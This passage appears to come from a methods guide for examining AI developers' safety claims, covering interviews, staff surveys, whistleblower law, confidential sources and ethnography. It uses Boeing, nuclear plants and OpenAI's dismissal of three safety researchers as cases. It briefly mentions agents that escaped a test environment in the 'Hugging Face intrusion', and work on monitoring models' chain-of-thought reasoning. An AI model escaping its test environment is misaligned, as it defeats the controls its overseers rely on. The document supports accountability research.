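The committee could ask such precise questions because it already had the documents. In November 2012 a Boeing engineer emailed colleagues about a simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the situation "catastrophic". Boeing repeated the finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. Teal said he learned of it only while preparing for the interview. By asking what he knew "at the time", the staff distinguished what he knew when he approved MCAS from what he had learned since.

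His answer was partly in his own interest, because it cleared him of hiding a known danger. But it also meant he had approved a system he did not understand, so it is more credible than a simple denial. An examiner could test it further by checking whether he was on the distribution list of any of the six documents.

Before the interviews, the examiner builds a timeline from dated records and notes the source of each entry. What people say goes in a separate column, so that a confident memory is not mistaken for a documented fact. It is usually best to let people give their account before showing them a document, because they may otherwise fit their memory to it. Few people remember exact dates, but many can say whether something happened before or after a holiday or a product launch.

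Suppose an access log shows staff using a model from Monday, but the safety sign-off is dated Thursday. An engineer remembers waiting for the review, while a product manager remembers it finishing the week before. One of them may be lying, the engineer's team may have received access later than others, or the manager may be thinking of an earlier version's review. The team's access records and the version number on the earlier review would help investigators tell which explanation is right.

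### People who left and people who stayed

Former employees can usually speak more freely than current ones, but they are not a random sample of the staff. Some left because they disagreed with the company. Others, like Murati and Sutskever, founded competitors. Their knowledge also ends on the day they left, and a safeguard that was missing then may exist now.

Current employees know more about present practice, but they are a selected group too, since those who objected most strongly may have left. They may believe in the company's mission, and their jobs and shares depend on its success. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) cites research in which groups behaved more dishonestly when their members shared the rewards, and suggests that a model's release or a rise in the company's value could be such a reward. Former employees who kept their shares have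 the same incentive.

An examiner should therefore ask both groups the same questions and apply the same standard to the answers. Statements that go against a person's interest or sympathies are worth looking for, such as when a critic says that a safety review was thorough, or a loyal manager admits that nobody read it.

Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) draws on about 300 interviews with around 260 people, including 90 current or former OpenAI staff and 40 people from companies such as Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as correspondence and other documents (Hendrix, *Decolonizing the Future*, 2025). Altman did not give her an interview (NPR, 2025). Hao told Hendrix that some of her sources love Altman and some hate him. She came to think that both groups were describing the same gift for persuasion, which is an asset to people who share his aims and a threat to people who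 don't. She would have found this harder to see if she had interviewed only one of the groups.

A book based on 300 interviews can still contain ordinary mistakes. In November 2025 Hao acknowledged that *Empire of AI* had overstated the water use of a data centre in Chile by a factor of 1,000 because of a unit conversion error. Hagey's *The Optimist* is not a fully independent check on *Empire of AI*, since the two books reportedly share many sources.

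### Confidentiality agreements and anonymity

Many employees have signed agreements not to disclose company information, and they may not know exactly what these cover. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* points out that they may fear breaking the agreement by talking to an outside reviewer. Staff may also hold back because the company could be held liable in court if there is evidence that it knew of a danger and did nothing. The law protects some disclosures despite such agreements, but an interviewer can't promise that a particular conversation will be protected. The interviewer can suggest independent legal advice and avoid asking for documents the person has no right to share. The company can help by telling staff in writing what they are free to discuss.

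These agreements also affect who takes part. If the people under the strictest terms all decline, the examiner hears mainly from those with less to disclose. The examiner should report how many people declined and any reasons they gave.

Some people will talk only if they aren't recorded. Four interviewees for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* refused recording because they saw it as a risk to their position, so the researchers took detailed notes. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), an early study of people working on responsible AI, recorded only 11 interviews, although it numbered at least 26 respondents. It found that people spoke more openly when they felt the interviewers understood their difficulties. An interviewer who shares the interviewee's outlook may gain trust this way, but may also forget to question assumptions they share.

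Removing names may not be enough to protect participants. Few people attend an important meeting, and "a former director who opposed the launch" might fit only one person. Field and colleagues replaced names, described employers in general terms and let participants review their quotations before publication. Such a review catches errors and reassures participants, but it also lets them soften what they said. An examiner who offers one should keep the original wording and note any substantive change.

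### Coding transcripts

Coding means attaching labels to passages in a transcript so the analyst can compare what different people said about the same thing. This makes it harder to build a report around the most quotable interview. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed and interviewed researchers in AI safety and ethics. Its first author drew up a list of codes from the research questions and from themes in the interviews. Two colleagues then coded independently to refine the list, and the whole team agreed on the final themes.

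Independent coding can reveal that a label is too vague. Suppose two people read 100 passages and mark those that describe pressure to release a model. They both mark 20 passages and both leave 60 unmarked, and each marks 10 that the other does not. They agree on 80% of the passages, but because each marks 30%, they would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is only moderate, so the coders should clarify the definition before they continue, for example by deciding whether a tight deadline counts if nobody complained about it.

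Field and colleagues used Claude for some of their coding. They gave it one anonymised transcript at a time and asked it to identify the person's position on set questions, with "unsure" as a possible answer. This saves a lot of work, but a person should code a sample separately to check the results. An examiner investigating Anthropic would also have reason not to send confidential interviews to Anthropic's own model.

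Counts from interviews depend heavily on how researchers code the answers. Field and colleagues report in their abstract that 17 of 25 participants expected companies to increasingly reserve their most capable research systems for internal use. In the results, they count 20 people who gave a clear answer on whether companies would release such systems. Half expected companies to keep them internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest said it would depend. The two counts may reflect slightly different questions, but a reader who sees only the 17 will get a stronger impression of agreement.

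When interviewees raise their own topics, not mentioning a view doesn't mean they disagree with it. *Big Picture AI Safety* explains that a count of seven out of its 17 respondents means at least seven held the view, because the subject did not come up in every interview.

### Surveys of safety culture in nuclear plants

Safety culture means the shared habits and expectations that shape how an organisation treats danger when safety requires giving something up. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Nvidia 75% for having "a strong risk culture", citing a passage in Nvidia's framework about building "risk-aware practices" into daily work. However, only the people doing that work can tell an examiner whether this happens.

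Some of the best evidence that staff surveys measure something real comes from nuclear power. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) describes a survey, carried out in the summer of 2010, of randomly chosen staff at 63 sites, or 97% of the operating nuclear plants in the United States. Of the 6,333 people invited, 48% responded and 2,876 gave usable answers. They rated their agreement with statements such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" from 1 to 7.

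The researchers then compared each site's average score with its record in 2010 and 2011. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and a correlation of −1 would mean that problems fell in a perfect straight line as scores rose. Asterisks mark correlations that would arise less than 5% of the time if there were no real relationship.

| Performance measure | Correlation with survey score, 2010 | Correlation with survey score, 2011 |
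|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Safety allegations made to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings with wider causes | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Recurring problems that worried the regulator | −0.23 | −0.26* |
| Extra oversight by the regulator | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Events due to human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
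| Power lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Workplace accidents | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Sites with better scores generally had fewer problems, but the relationship is modest. A correlation of −0.37 means that the survey accounts for about 14% of the variation between sites in unplanned shutdowns. Chance is a poor explanation for the overall pattern, because 13 of the 22 correlations with the overall score were significant and chance alone would produce about one. The 22 include correlations with two narrower measures that the table leaves out.

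Single results are less reliable. Staff ratings of training had the strongest correlation with shutdowns in 2010, at −0.46, but the following year the correlation was only −0.09. Cause and effect are also unclear. The 2010 records cover months before the survey, so a series of shutdowns could have lowered people's opinion of their plant. The 2011 results avoid that problem, but bad management may have caused both low scores in one year and more breakdowns in the next. The measures did not include nuclear accidents, because these are too rare to correlate with survey scores.

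Nearly everyone surveyed agreed with statements such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", which averaged 6.54 out of 7 and had little connection with performance. Statements about whether people at the plant promptly identified and reported problems were more closely connected with performance. Staff at an AI developer would probably also agree that safety is their responsibility, so it would be more useful to ask whether anyone had shortened or skipped a safety test in the past six months.

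*Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power* reports that a scale designed to measure safety culture failed to distinguish between groups at one plant that should have differed. The published variance figures in the study by Morrow and colleagues imply that only about 6% of the variation in individual scores was between sites. The rest was among colleagues at the same site, so a few answers from each company would be a poor way to rank AI developers.

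Nobody could repeat the nuclear study on frontier developers, because there are too few of them. With six companies, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.81 to be statistically significant. It makes more sense to compare teams within one company, or the same team's answers over time.

### Boeing's survey on undue pressure

In November 2016, while Boeing was seeking certification for the 737 MAX, it surveyed the employees who checked its aircraft on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration. More than 520 took part. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House Transportation Committee, which published them in its 2020 report. Of those who responded, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of that group had experienced it more than once. In a letter to colleagues, DeFazio and Larsen, two leading members of the committee, added that 29% were concerned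 about the consequences of reporting such pressure.

When the committee asked Muilenburg about the 39%, he replied that 97% of the employees surveyed understood the process for reporting undue pressure. Both figures can be true, since people may know how to report pressure and still be afraid to do it. A company that controls a survey can choose which answer to quote, so an examiner should ask for the full questionnaire and all the results.

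The survey recorded people's perceptions of "undue pressure", which can mean different things to different people, and it does not establish that pressure caused the crashes. But about 200 people whose job was to protect safety had reported such pressure almost two years before the first crash. Their comments gave Boeing specific problems to investigate, including heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion about their dual role. The House Transportation Committee (2020) also cites a draft survey of FAA staff, in which many said that senior leaders cared more about helping the industry reach its goals. An examiner who wants to know how much pressure a developer exerts could therefore survey the officials and outside evaluators who deal with it.

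### People who do not answer

Suppose an AI developer asks its 400 staff whether they have felt pressure to weaken or skip a safety test. Of the 240 who answer, 24 say yes. The company could truthfully announce that 10% of respondents reported pressure, but 160 people did not respond. The true share of staff who felt pressure could be anywhere from 6% (24 of 400), if none of those 160 had, to 46% (184 of 400), if all of them had. The survey alone can't narrow that range, even if everyone who answered was honest.

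Both extremes are unlikely, but it is hard to know which is closer to the truth. People under pressure may be too busy or too frightened to respond, or they may be especially keen to complain. If non-respondents were twice as likely as respondents to have felt pressure, the true share would be 14%.

The best remedy is to choose some of the missing people at random and try hard to reach everyone chosen. Suppose an outside interviewer speaks in confidence to 40 of the 160, and 12 report pressure. That suggests about 48 among the 160, and 72 in the whole company, or 18%. Allowing for the small sample, the true figure is probably between 13% and 23%, a much narrower range than 6% to 46%.

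The same arithmetic applies to Boeing. If it had invited 1,000 people, for instance, the share who had experienced undue pressure could have been anywhere from 20% to 68%. But roughly 200 people said yes, regardless of how many didn't respond, and that number was large enough to justify an investigation.

Staff are more likely to answer honestly if an outside body runs the survey, keeps individual answers from the company and does not publish results for very small teams. Respondents also need a way to indicate that they have had no chance to observe something, an option that Morrow and colleagues provided. Managers should not make the score a target, because a company could raise it with a publicity campaign while junior staff remained just as reluctant to stop a test. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, warns against treating safety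 culture as a tool that a company can deploy. It describes culture as something that makes certain actions acceptable, such as a junior pilot overruling a senior one.

Carroll's *Safety Culture as an Ongoing Process* describes a nuclear plant department that seemed to have a problem with its safety culture and used a survey as an opportunity for inquiry and learning rather than as a final verdict. An outside examiner can do something similar by starting interviews with the teams that had unusually low scores or unusually few responses.

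## Whistleblowers and confidential sources

A whistleblower reports wrongdoing or danger inside their own organisation to someone who may be able to act on it. For example, a whistleblower gave Congress Boeing's survey on undue pressure. A confidential source gives an outsider information on condition of not being named. The same person can be both, but the law may protect a report to a regulator without protecting a conversation with a journalist or researcher.

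### Who exposes corporate fraud

The best evidence on how much insiders matter concerns financial fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) identifies who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It credits employees with 17% of the detections, more than the auditors whose job was to check the accounts (10%). The media and industry regulators accounted for 13% each, and the Securities and Exchange Commission for 7%.

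Of the employees who exposed fraud and whose names became known, 82% said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Financial rewards seem to have encouraged employees to come forward. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can receive a share of what it recovers, and this applies to much of healthcare because the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds and 14% of those in other industries. Healthcare may differ in other ways that explain some of this gap.

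The sample contains only frauds that were exposed, so it can't show how often employees who know of a fraud stay silent. A misleading claim about a model's safety may also be legal, unlike financial fraud. But AI has no long-established profession of safety auditors and few specialist regulators, so outsiders may depend on insiders even more.

### How much fraud stays hidden

*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), a later paper by the same three economists, estimates how much fraud goes undetected. They used the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, after the scandal at its client Enron. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for problems Andersen had missed. Investors and journalists also examined these companies more closely.

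The share of companies caught committing fraud equals the share committing it multiplied by the chance of being caught. If Andersen's former clients were as likely as other companies to have committed fraud, any difference in how often it came to light must come from the difference in scrutiny. Suppose, with invented figures, that investigators found fraud at 9% of the former Andersen clients and 3% of other companies. At least 9% of each group must then have committed fraud, so ordinary scrutiny caught at most a third of the fraudulent companies in the second group.

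The economists also found a figure of roughly one third. They estimate that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%.

The inference depends most on the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If they had been twice as likely to commit fraud, the invented figures would imply that ordinary scrutiny caught two thirds of frauds. The economists compared the two groups before the collapse and found little sign of such a difference. They also had to assume that the extra scrutiny exposed old frauds rather than producing more false accusations. If the extra scrutiny missed some frauds, the true detection rate was below a third.

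The one-third figure doesn't apply to AI safety claims, but the study is a good reason not to assume that the known problems are the only ones, particularly when insiders have little protection.

### What whistleblower law covers

California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act protect some people who report problems at AI developers. The leading U.S. federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties.

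| | SB 53 (California) | EU AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | In force | In force for whistleblowers since August 2026 | Pending |
| Who has protection | Employees, with wider protection for those who manage severe risks | Current and former workers, contractors, suppliers' staff and job applicants | Current and former employees and contractors |
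| What they may report | Violations of SB 53, and dangers from a "catastrophic risk" | Breaches of the AI Act | Violations of federal law, security flaws that could let someone steal advanced AI, and failures to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" |
| Who may receive the report | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and some colleagues who can investigate | The employer or public authorities, and in limited cases the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, and colleagues who can act |

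SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against employees for protected reports or using contracts to prevent such reports. The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals a violation or danger, according to the legal database Counsel Stack, so an employee who makes an honest and reasonable mistake is still protected.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes two tiers of protection. The law protects any employee who reports a violation of it, but only "covered employees" are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it is unclear how broad that definition is. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities would probably qualify, but an engineer who happens to see a worrying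 log might not. Lawmakers removed contractors from the protections before the bill passed, according to a California Assembly analysis, so SB 53 would not have protected a contractor who noticed that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off.

Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* says the company must update the employee who reported the concern every month and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding any officer or director accused in the report. These deadlines create dated records that an examiner can ask for, although the company still runs the investigation.

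The AI Act relies on the EU's general Whistleblower Directive of 2019. People may report to the authorities without telling their employer first. They may go public if the authorities fail to act in time, if there is an imminent danger to the public, or if reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation or be unlikely to work. Once someone shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm at work, the employer has to prove that it acted for other reasons. However, the protection works through member states' laws, so it may be of little use to someone employed in San Francisco.

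Grassley's bill would let a whistleblower complain to the Secretary of Labor and go to a federal court if there was no final decision within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) notes that the bill offers no financial reward, though the fraud research suggests one would increase reporting. Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November.

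Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed similar protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress was still negotiating at the start of December. A separate House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, has its own whistleblower provisions. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the draft would also block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Whistleblowers in California would need to know whether the block covered SB 53's protections.

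### Dangers that break no law

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but a developer can take a serious risk without breaking any law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses the Hugging Face intrusion as an example. If an OpenAI employee had seen beforehand that agents could escape the test environment and had warned a government body, it is unclear whether any law would have protected that person. The federal standard for "substantial and specific" dangers applies only to government employees, and most state laws require a violation.

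SB 53 covers some conduct that is dangerous but legal, though its threshold is high. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The employee in the example would have had to argue that the escape could lead to a cyberattack on that scale, which is hard before anyone knows what the agents will attack.

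Sayidali and colleagues prefer the federal bill because it covers dangers well short of catastrophe. But the bill protects reports of a *failure to respond appropriately* to a danger. An employee who warned of a new danger before management had a chance to deal with it might therefore have a weaker claim than one who waited and saw management do nothing, although a sensible law would encourage the earlier warning.

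The EU narrows the gap differently. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so failing to address one may itself break the law.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

Legal protections for whistleblowers matter less if people have signed away their right to speak. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to disparage the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left in April 2024 after losing confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly. He refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million of equity at risk. After press coverage, OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

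In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing such agreements against criticism about risk, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill lists an independent organisation among the protected recipients. The omission matters in the case of three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026.

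### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest public account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

All three worked on safety. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper on "chain-of-thought" monitoring, with Wang among the co-authors. The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out as it works towards an answer, and researchers read it to catch misbehaviour. In August 2026, Balesni and others at OpenAI drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that would hide this reasoning. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up,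 and had signed a petition for it along with more than a thousand other AI company employees.

On 1 September, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Within weeks, OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages on Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Greenblatt had made a similar proposal about chains of thought and had worked on METR's investigation under contract. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

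#### What each side says

Korbak says OpenAI told him that he had lost its trust because of how he communicated with METR. In a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), he wrote that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He says he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it.

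Wang says OpenAI told her the reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account in Financial Express, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked, and when she later opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive immediately. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

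OpenAI says that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. It told NPR that they had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, NPR report carried by KJZZ). In its 9 October statement, it referred to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, but it has not said publicly what the breach was.

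#### What outsiders can and cannot establish

Neither side disputes the dismissals, the use of Signal or Korbak's assignment to work with METR. OpenAI says Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the sole reason for the dismissals. Much of the rest depends on records that only OpenAI or the researchers hold.

| Question | The researchers | OpenAI | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
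| Did they mishandle confidential information? | No, and they shared none outside the company | Yes, repeatedly | The investigators' report and any surviving messages |
| Did the rules allow their contact with outsiders? | They followed the norms of the time | They broke clear policies | The policies in force that summer, and Balesni's permission |
| What did Wang do wrong? | She opened one email by mistake | It had no problem with her access itself | The mailbox log and her requests to IT |
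| Did their criticism contribute to the dismissals? | Yes | No | Managers' messages, and OpenAI's treatment of others who broke the same rules |

The timing is only weak evidence of retaliation. A company that wanted to silence critics might have dismissed these three, but people who often talk to outsiders are also natural suspects in a leak investigation. The missing Signal messages are also inconclusive. They might have contained secrets, but Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, so innocent people would often use them too.

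Some evidence favours OpenAI. Korbak had recently written in public that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and Balesni had put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%. Both had kept their jobs. But OpenAI may have tolerated general criticism and objected to a campaign over a particular design, or it may have lost patience after The Information's story.

OpenAI's lack of detail is hard to interpret. Employers often keep such matters private, for legal reasons and out of fairness to the people involved. If the researchers themselves received no written reasons, privacy does not explain that, although a company expecting a lawsuit might prefer to put little in writing.

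Mowshowitz writes on his blog, thezvi, that outsiders are right to be sceptical given OpenAI's record. In April 2024, the company dismissed the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He has also said he was really dismissed for taking security concerns to the board. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. These cases justify a closer look, but the reasons for both dismissals are disputed, and an examiner would need more evidence to establish that either was retaliation.

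Both explanations could also be partly true. OpenAI might have found a real violation and punished it more harshly because of who committed it. Grassley's bill would handle such cases with a standard borrowed from aviation law. The employee must show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

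The researchers would first need to have made a report that the law protects, though. Warnings to their managers might count under SB 53 if the danger was severe enough, but Korbak's conversations with METR probably would not, because METR is a private nonprofit. Current law gives little protection to staff who talk to outside evaluators.

### Staff contact with outside evaluators

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues had said they were "afraid to talk to third parties now, and are afraid of raising safety concerns". The three made a similar claim in an open letter on 8 October and asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside organisations. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang says she worries that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

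This evidence is second-hand and comes from people in a dispute with the company. OpenAI says many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations. Mowshowitz noted that current staff had not commented publicly, but they would probably stay quiet whether they were afraid or just thought the matter private. An examiner could learn more by comparing how many employees contacted evaluators before and after 1 October, or by commissioning an outside body to survey employees anonymously.

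Still, OpenAI's staff will probably be warier of talking to outsiders, even if the company acted properly. The public doesn't know which rule the three broke, and if their colleagues don't know either, their safest choice is to avoid outsiders. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing its rules, without revealing anything about the three cases. Anthropic gave its staff a clearer instruction in October, telling them to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as the design of its models. The four assessors that OpenAI signed up in November will learn less if employees are afraid to speak to them.

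### Handling a confidential source

Before a source reveals anything important, the examiner and the source need to agree on what the examiner may publish, how to describe the source, and who else will know the source's name. They should spell out these terms, because "off the record" means different things to different people. The examiner should promise only what they can deliver. California's constitution protects journalists from contempt of court for refusing to name a source, but an academic or auditor probably couldn't rely on that protection.

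#### Legal advice

The source should have their own lawyer, independent of the examiner, preferably before handing over any documents, because legal protection depends on who receives the information. California's SB 53, for example, protects a covered employee who warns the state's attorney general about a catastrophic risk, but not for sending the same warning to a reporter. The examiner should tell the source this even if it means losing the story. Some nonprofits, such as Whistleblower Aid, represent whistleblowers for free.

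#### Authentication

A genuine source can supply a false document. In September 2004, CBS News broadcast a story about President George W. Bush's military service based on memos supposedly from his late commander's files. CBS had only copies, and the man who supplied them later admitted lying about where he got them. Twelve days after the broadcast, the network said it could not prove the memos were authentic.

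An examiner should ask how the source got a document, and check its dates, job titles and technical details against records from elsewhere. It helps to see the whole document, because a genuine page can mislead when read without the next one. The examiner should also consider whether the source's job would have given them access to what they describe, and ask for an explanation if it seems unlikely, as when a contractor claims to have seen board minutes.

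Checking a document with the organisation it came from can expose the source. In 2017, The Intercept, an American news site, gave the US government a copy of a secret intelligence report so that officials could confirm it was real. According to the FBI, creases in the copy suggested that someone had printed the report. Six people had printed it, and one of them, Reality Winner, had emailed The Intercept from her work computer. She was sentenced to more than five years in prison. The Intercept's editor later acknowledged that its handling of the document had fallen short of its own standards. Asking an organisation about the facts in a document is usually safer than showing it the copy.

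#### Corroboration

A genuine document may still be wrong or incomplete, so the examiner has to check it against other sources. Korbak, Balesni and Wang can each give first-hand evidence of what OpenAI told them when it dismissed them. But they may all be relying on the same few friends for whether their former colleagues are afraid, so their agreement on that adds little. The examiner should also ask what the source wants to happen, because the answer can suggest which facts they have left out, though a source with a grievance may be telling the truth.

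#### Limiting identifying detail

Details that are harmless separately can identify a person when they appear together. Suppose 40 people could open a certain slide deck and 12 attended the meeting where a manager presented it, but only 5 did both. A report that quotes the deck and describes the meeting narrows the possible sources to those 5. If it also mentions that the source works in security, only one person may fit.

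Before publication, the examiner should list every detail that came from the source and estimate how many people could have known all of them. Readers can usually do without the exact date or the wording of a message. If the finding makes no sense without a detail that points to one person, the source should decide whether to accept the risk. The examiner shouldn't invent a false detail to disguise the source, because readers would have a reason to doubt the rest.

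#### The company's chance to reply

The company should hear every serious allegation before publication, in enough detail to answer it and with enough time to check its records. Precise questions work best. Asking "Did staff use this model before the review finished on 12 May?" might produce a log that settles the matter. But a precise question can also reveal the source, so the examiner should check the questions, as well as the report, for identifying details and, where possible, base them on facts that many people know.

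OpenAI's replies about the dismissals show why this step matters. Without them, readers of the Journal's report might have concluded that OpenAI dismissed the researchers just for using Signal, or Wang just for having access to a mailbox. OpenAI denies both. The examiner should print the substance of a reply and say which parts have supporting evidence. If a company says only that an allegation is false, the examiner can ask which part is false and what record would show it.

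## Observing a laboratory from the inside

Nobody from outside OpenAI watched how its managers dealt with Korbak, Balesni and Wang in the months before their dismissal, so the public has to rely on accounts from people with a stake in the matter. Ethnography, a method from anthropology, can reduce this dependence. An ethnographer spends months or years among the people they study, records what they do as well as what they say, and tries to work out why it makes sense to them. The method suits questions about habits that people no longer notice and so can't describe well in an interview.

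An observer's basic record is the field note. For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), a researcher followed a small team building a system on a large language model. The team met for 30 minutes every day and held two longer-term planning meetings a week with its main stakeholder. The researcher took brief notes during meetings, expanded them the same day and wrote a weekly memo about what they might mean. The researcher also asked short questions straight after revealing moments, such as when evaluators' scores conflicted, and held longer interviews after the team had completed several rounds of evaluation. The notes covered both the team's formal process and the informal workarounds it relied on.

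Notes written on the day of an event are better evidence than memories. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) describes his time as a junior employee between October 2022 and May 2023. He wrote very little down, so he gives the gist of conversations. He warns that he remembers the emotionally intense moments best, and that these are easier to share within the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. Field notes would include the dull moments too, such as ten reviews in a row where nobody asked about a test.

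### Laura Nader's case for studying up

In 1972 Laura Nader, an anthropologist at Berkeley, published an essay called "Up the Anthropologist". She criticised her field for studying villagers, migrants and the poor, but rarely the companies and government agencies whose decisions shaped those people's lives. She urged anthropologists to "study up", meaning to research people and institutions that hold power. She argued on scientific grounds that a researcher can't explain why a neighbourhood is poor by looking only at its residents, and on democratic grounds that citizens can't influence institutions without knowing how they work in practice.

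Studying up, or researching powerful people, was meant to accompany research on people with less power, not replace it. Souleles, in *How to Study People Who Do Not Want to be Studied*, describes the aim as recording the wider social circuit that connects the two groups. At an AI developer, this could mean following a safeguard from the executive who approved it to the contractors who work with it every day.

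Powerful people can keep researchers out, and Monahan and Fisher note that they may be more likely than others to do so. Nader argued that anthropologists had won over suspicious people before, and could use interviews, memoirs and documents where they couldn't live alongside their subjects. Few anthropologists had been trained to work this way, though. González (2012) had learned to observe farmers in rural Mexico, and had to find other methods when he investigated the Human Terrain System, an experimental Pentagon programme that placed social scientists in combat units.

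### How Gusterson, Ho and Forsythe got in

Hugh Gusterson arrived in Livermore, California, in 1987 to study the physicists who designed nuclear weapons at the laboratory there. He had no security clearance and could not watch them do secret work, so he got to know them outside the laboratory. In a Guernica interview, he recalls living with laboratory staff in three houses over two years and going to various churches on Sundays.

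Gusterson later named this approach "polymorphous engagement". The researcher meets people in many places, sometimes by telephone or online, and collects whatever evidence is available. Rubinstein (1998), in *Methodological Challenges in the Ethnographic Study of Multilateral Peacekeeping*, quotes Gusterson's warning that those who study up may have to reduce or give up participant observation, in which a researcher shares people's daily life while studying it.

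The laboratory publicly argued that it had to explode weapons underground to be sure they still worked. Gusterson found that who counted as an expert also depended on the tests. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, he writes that younger designers learned their trade through the tests and that the laboratory tested people as much as weapons. A test ban therefore threatened how staff earned their standing, a concern that would not have appeared in a technical report on reliability.

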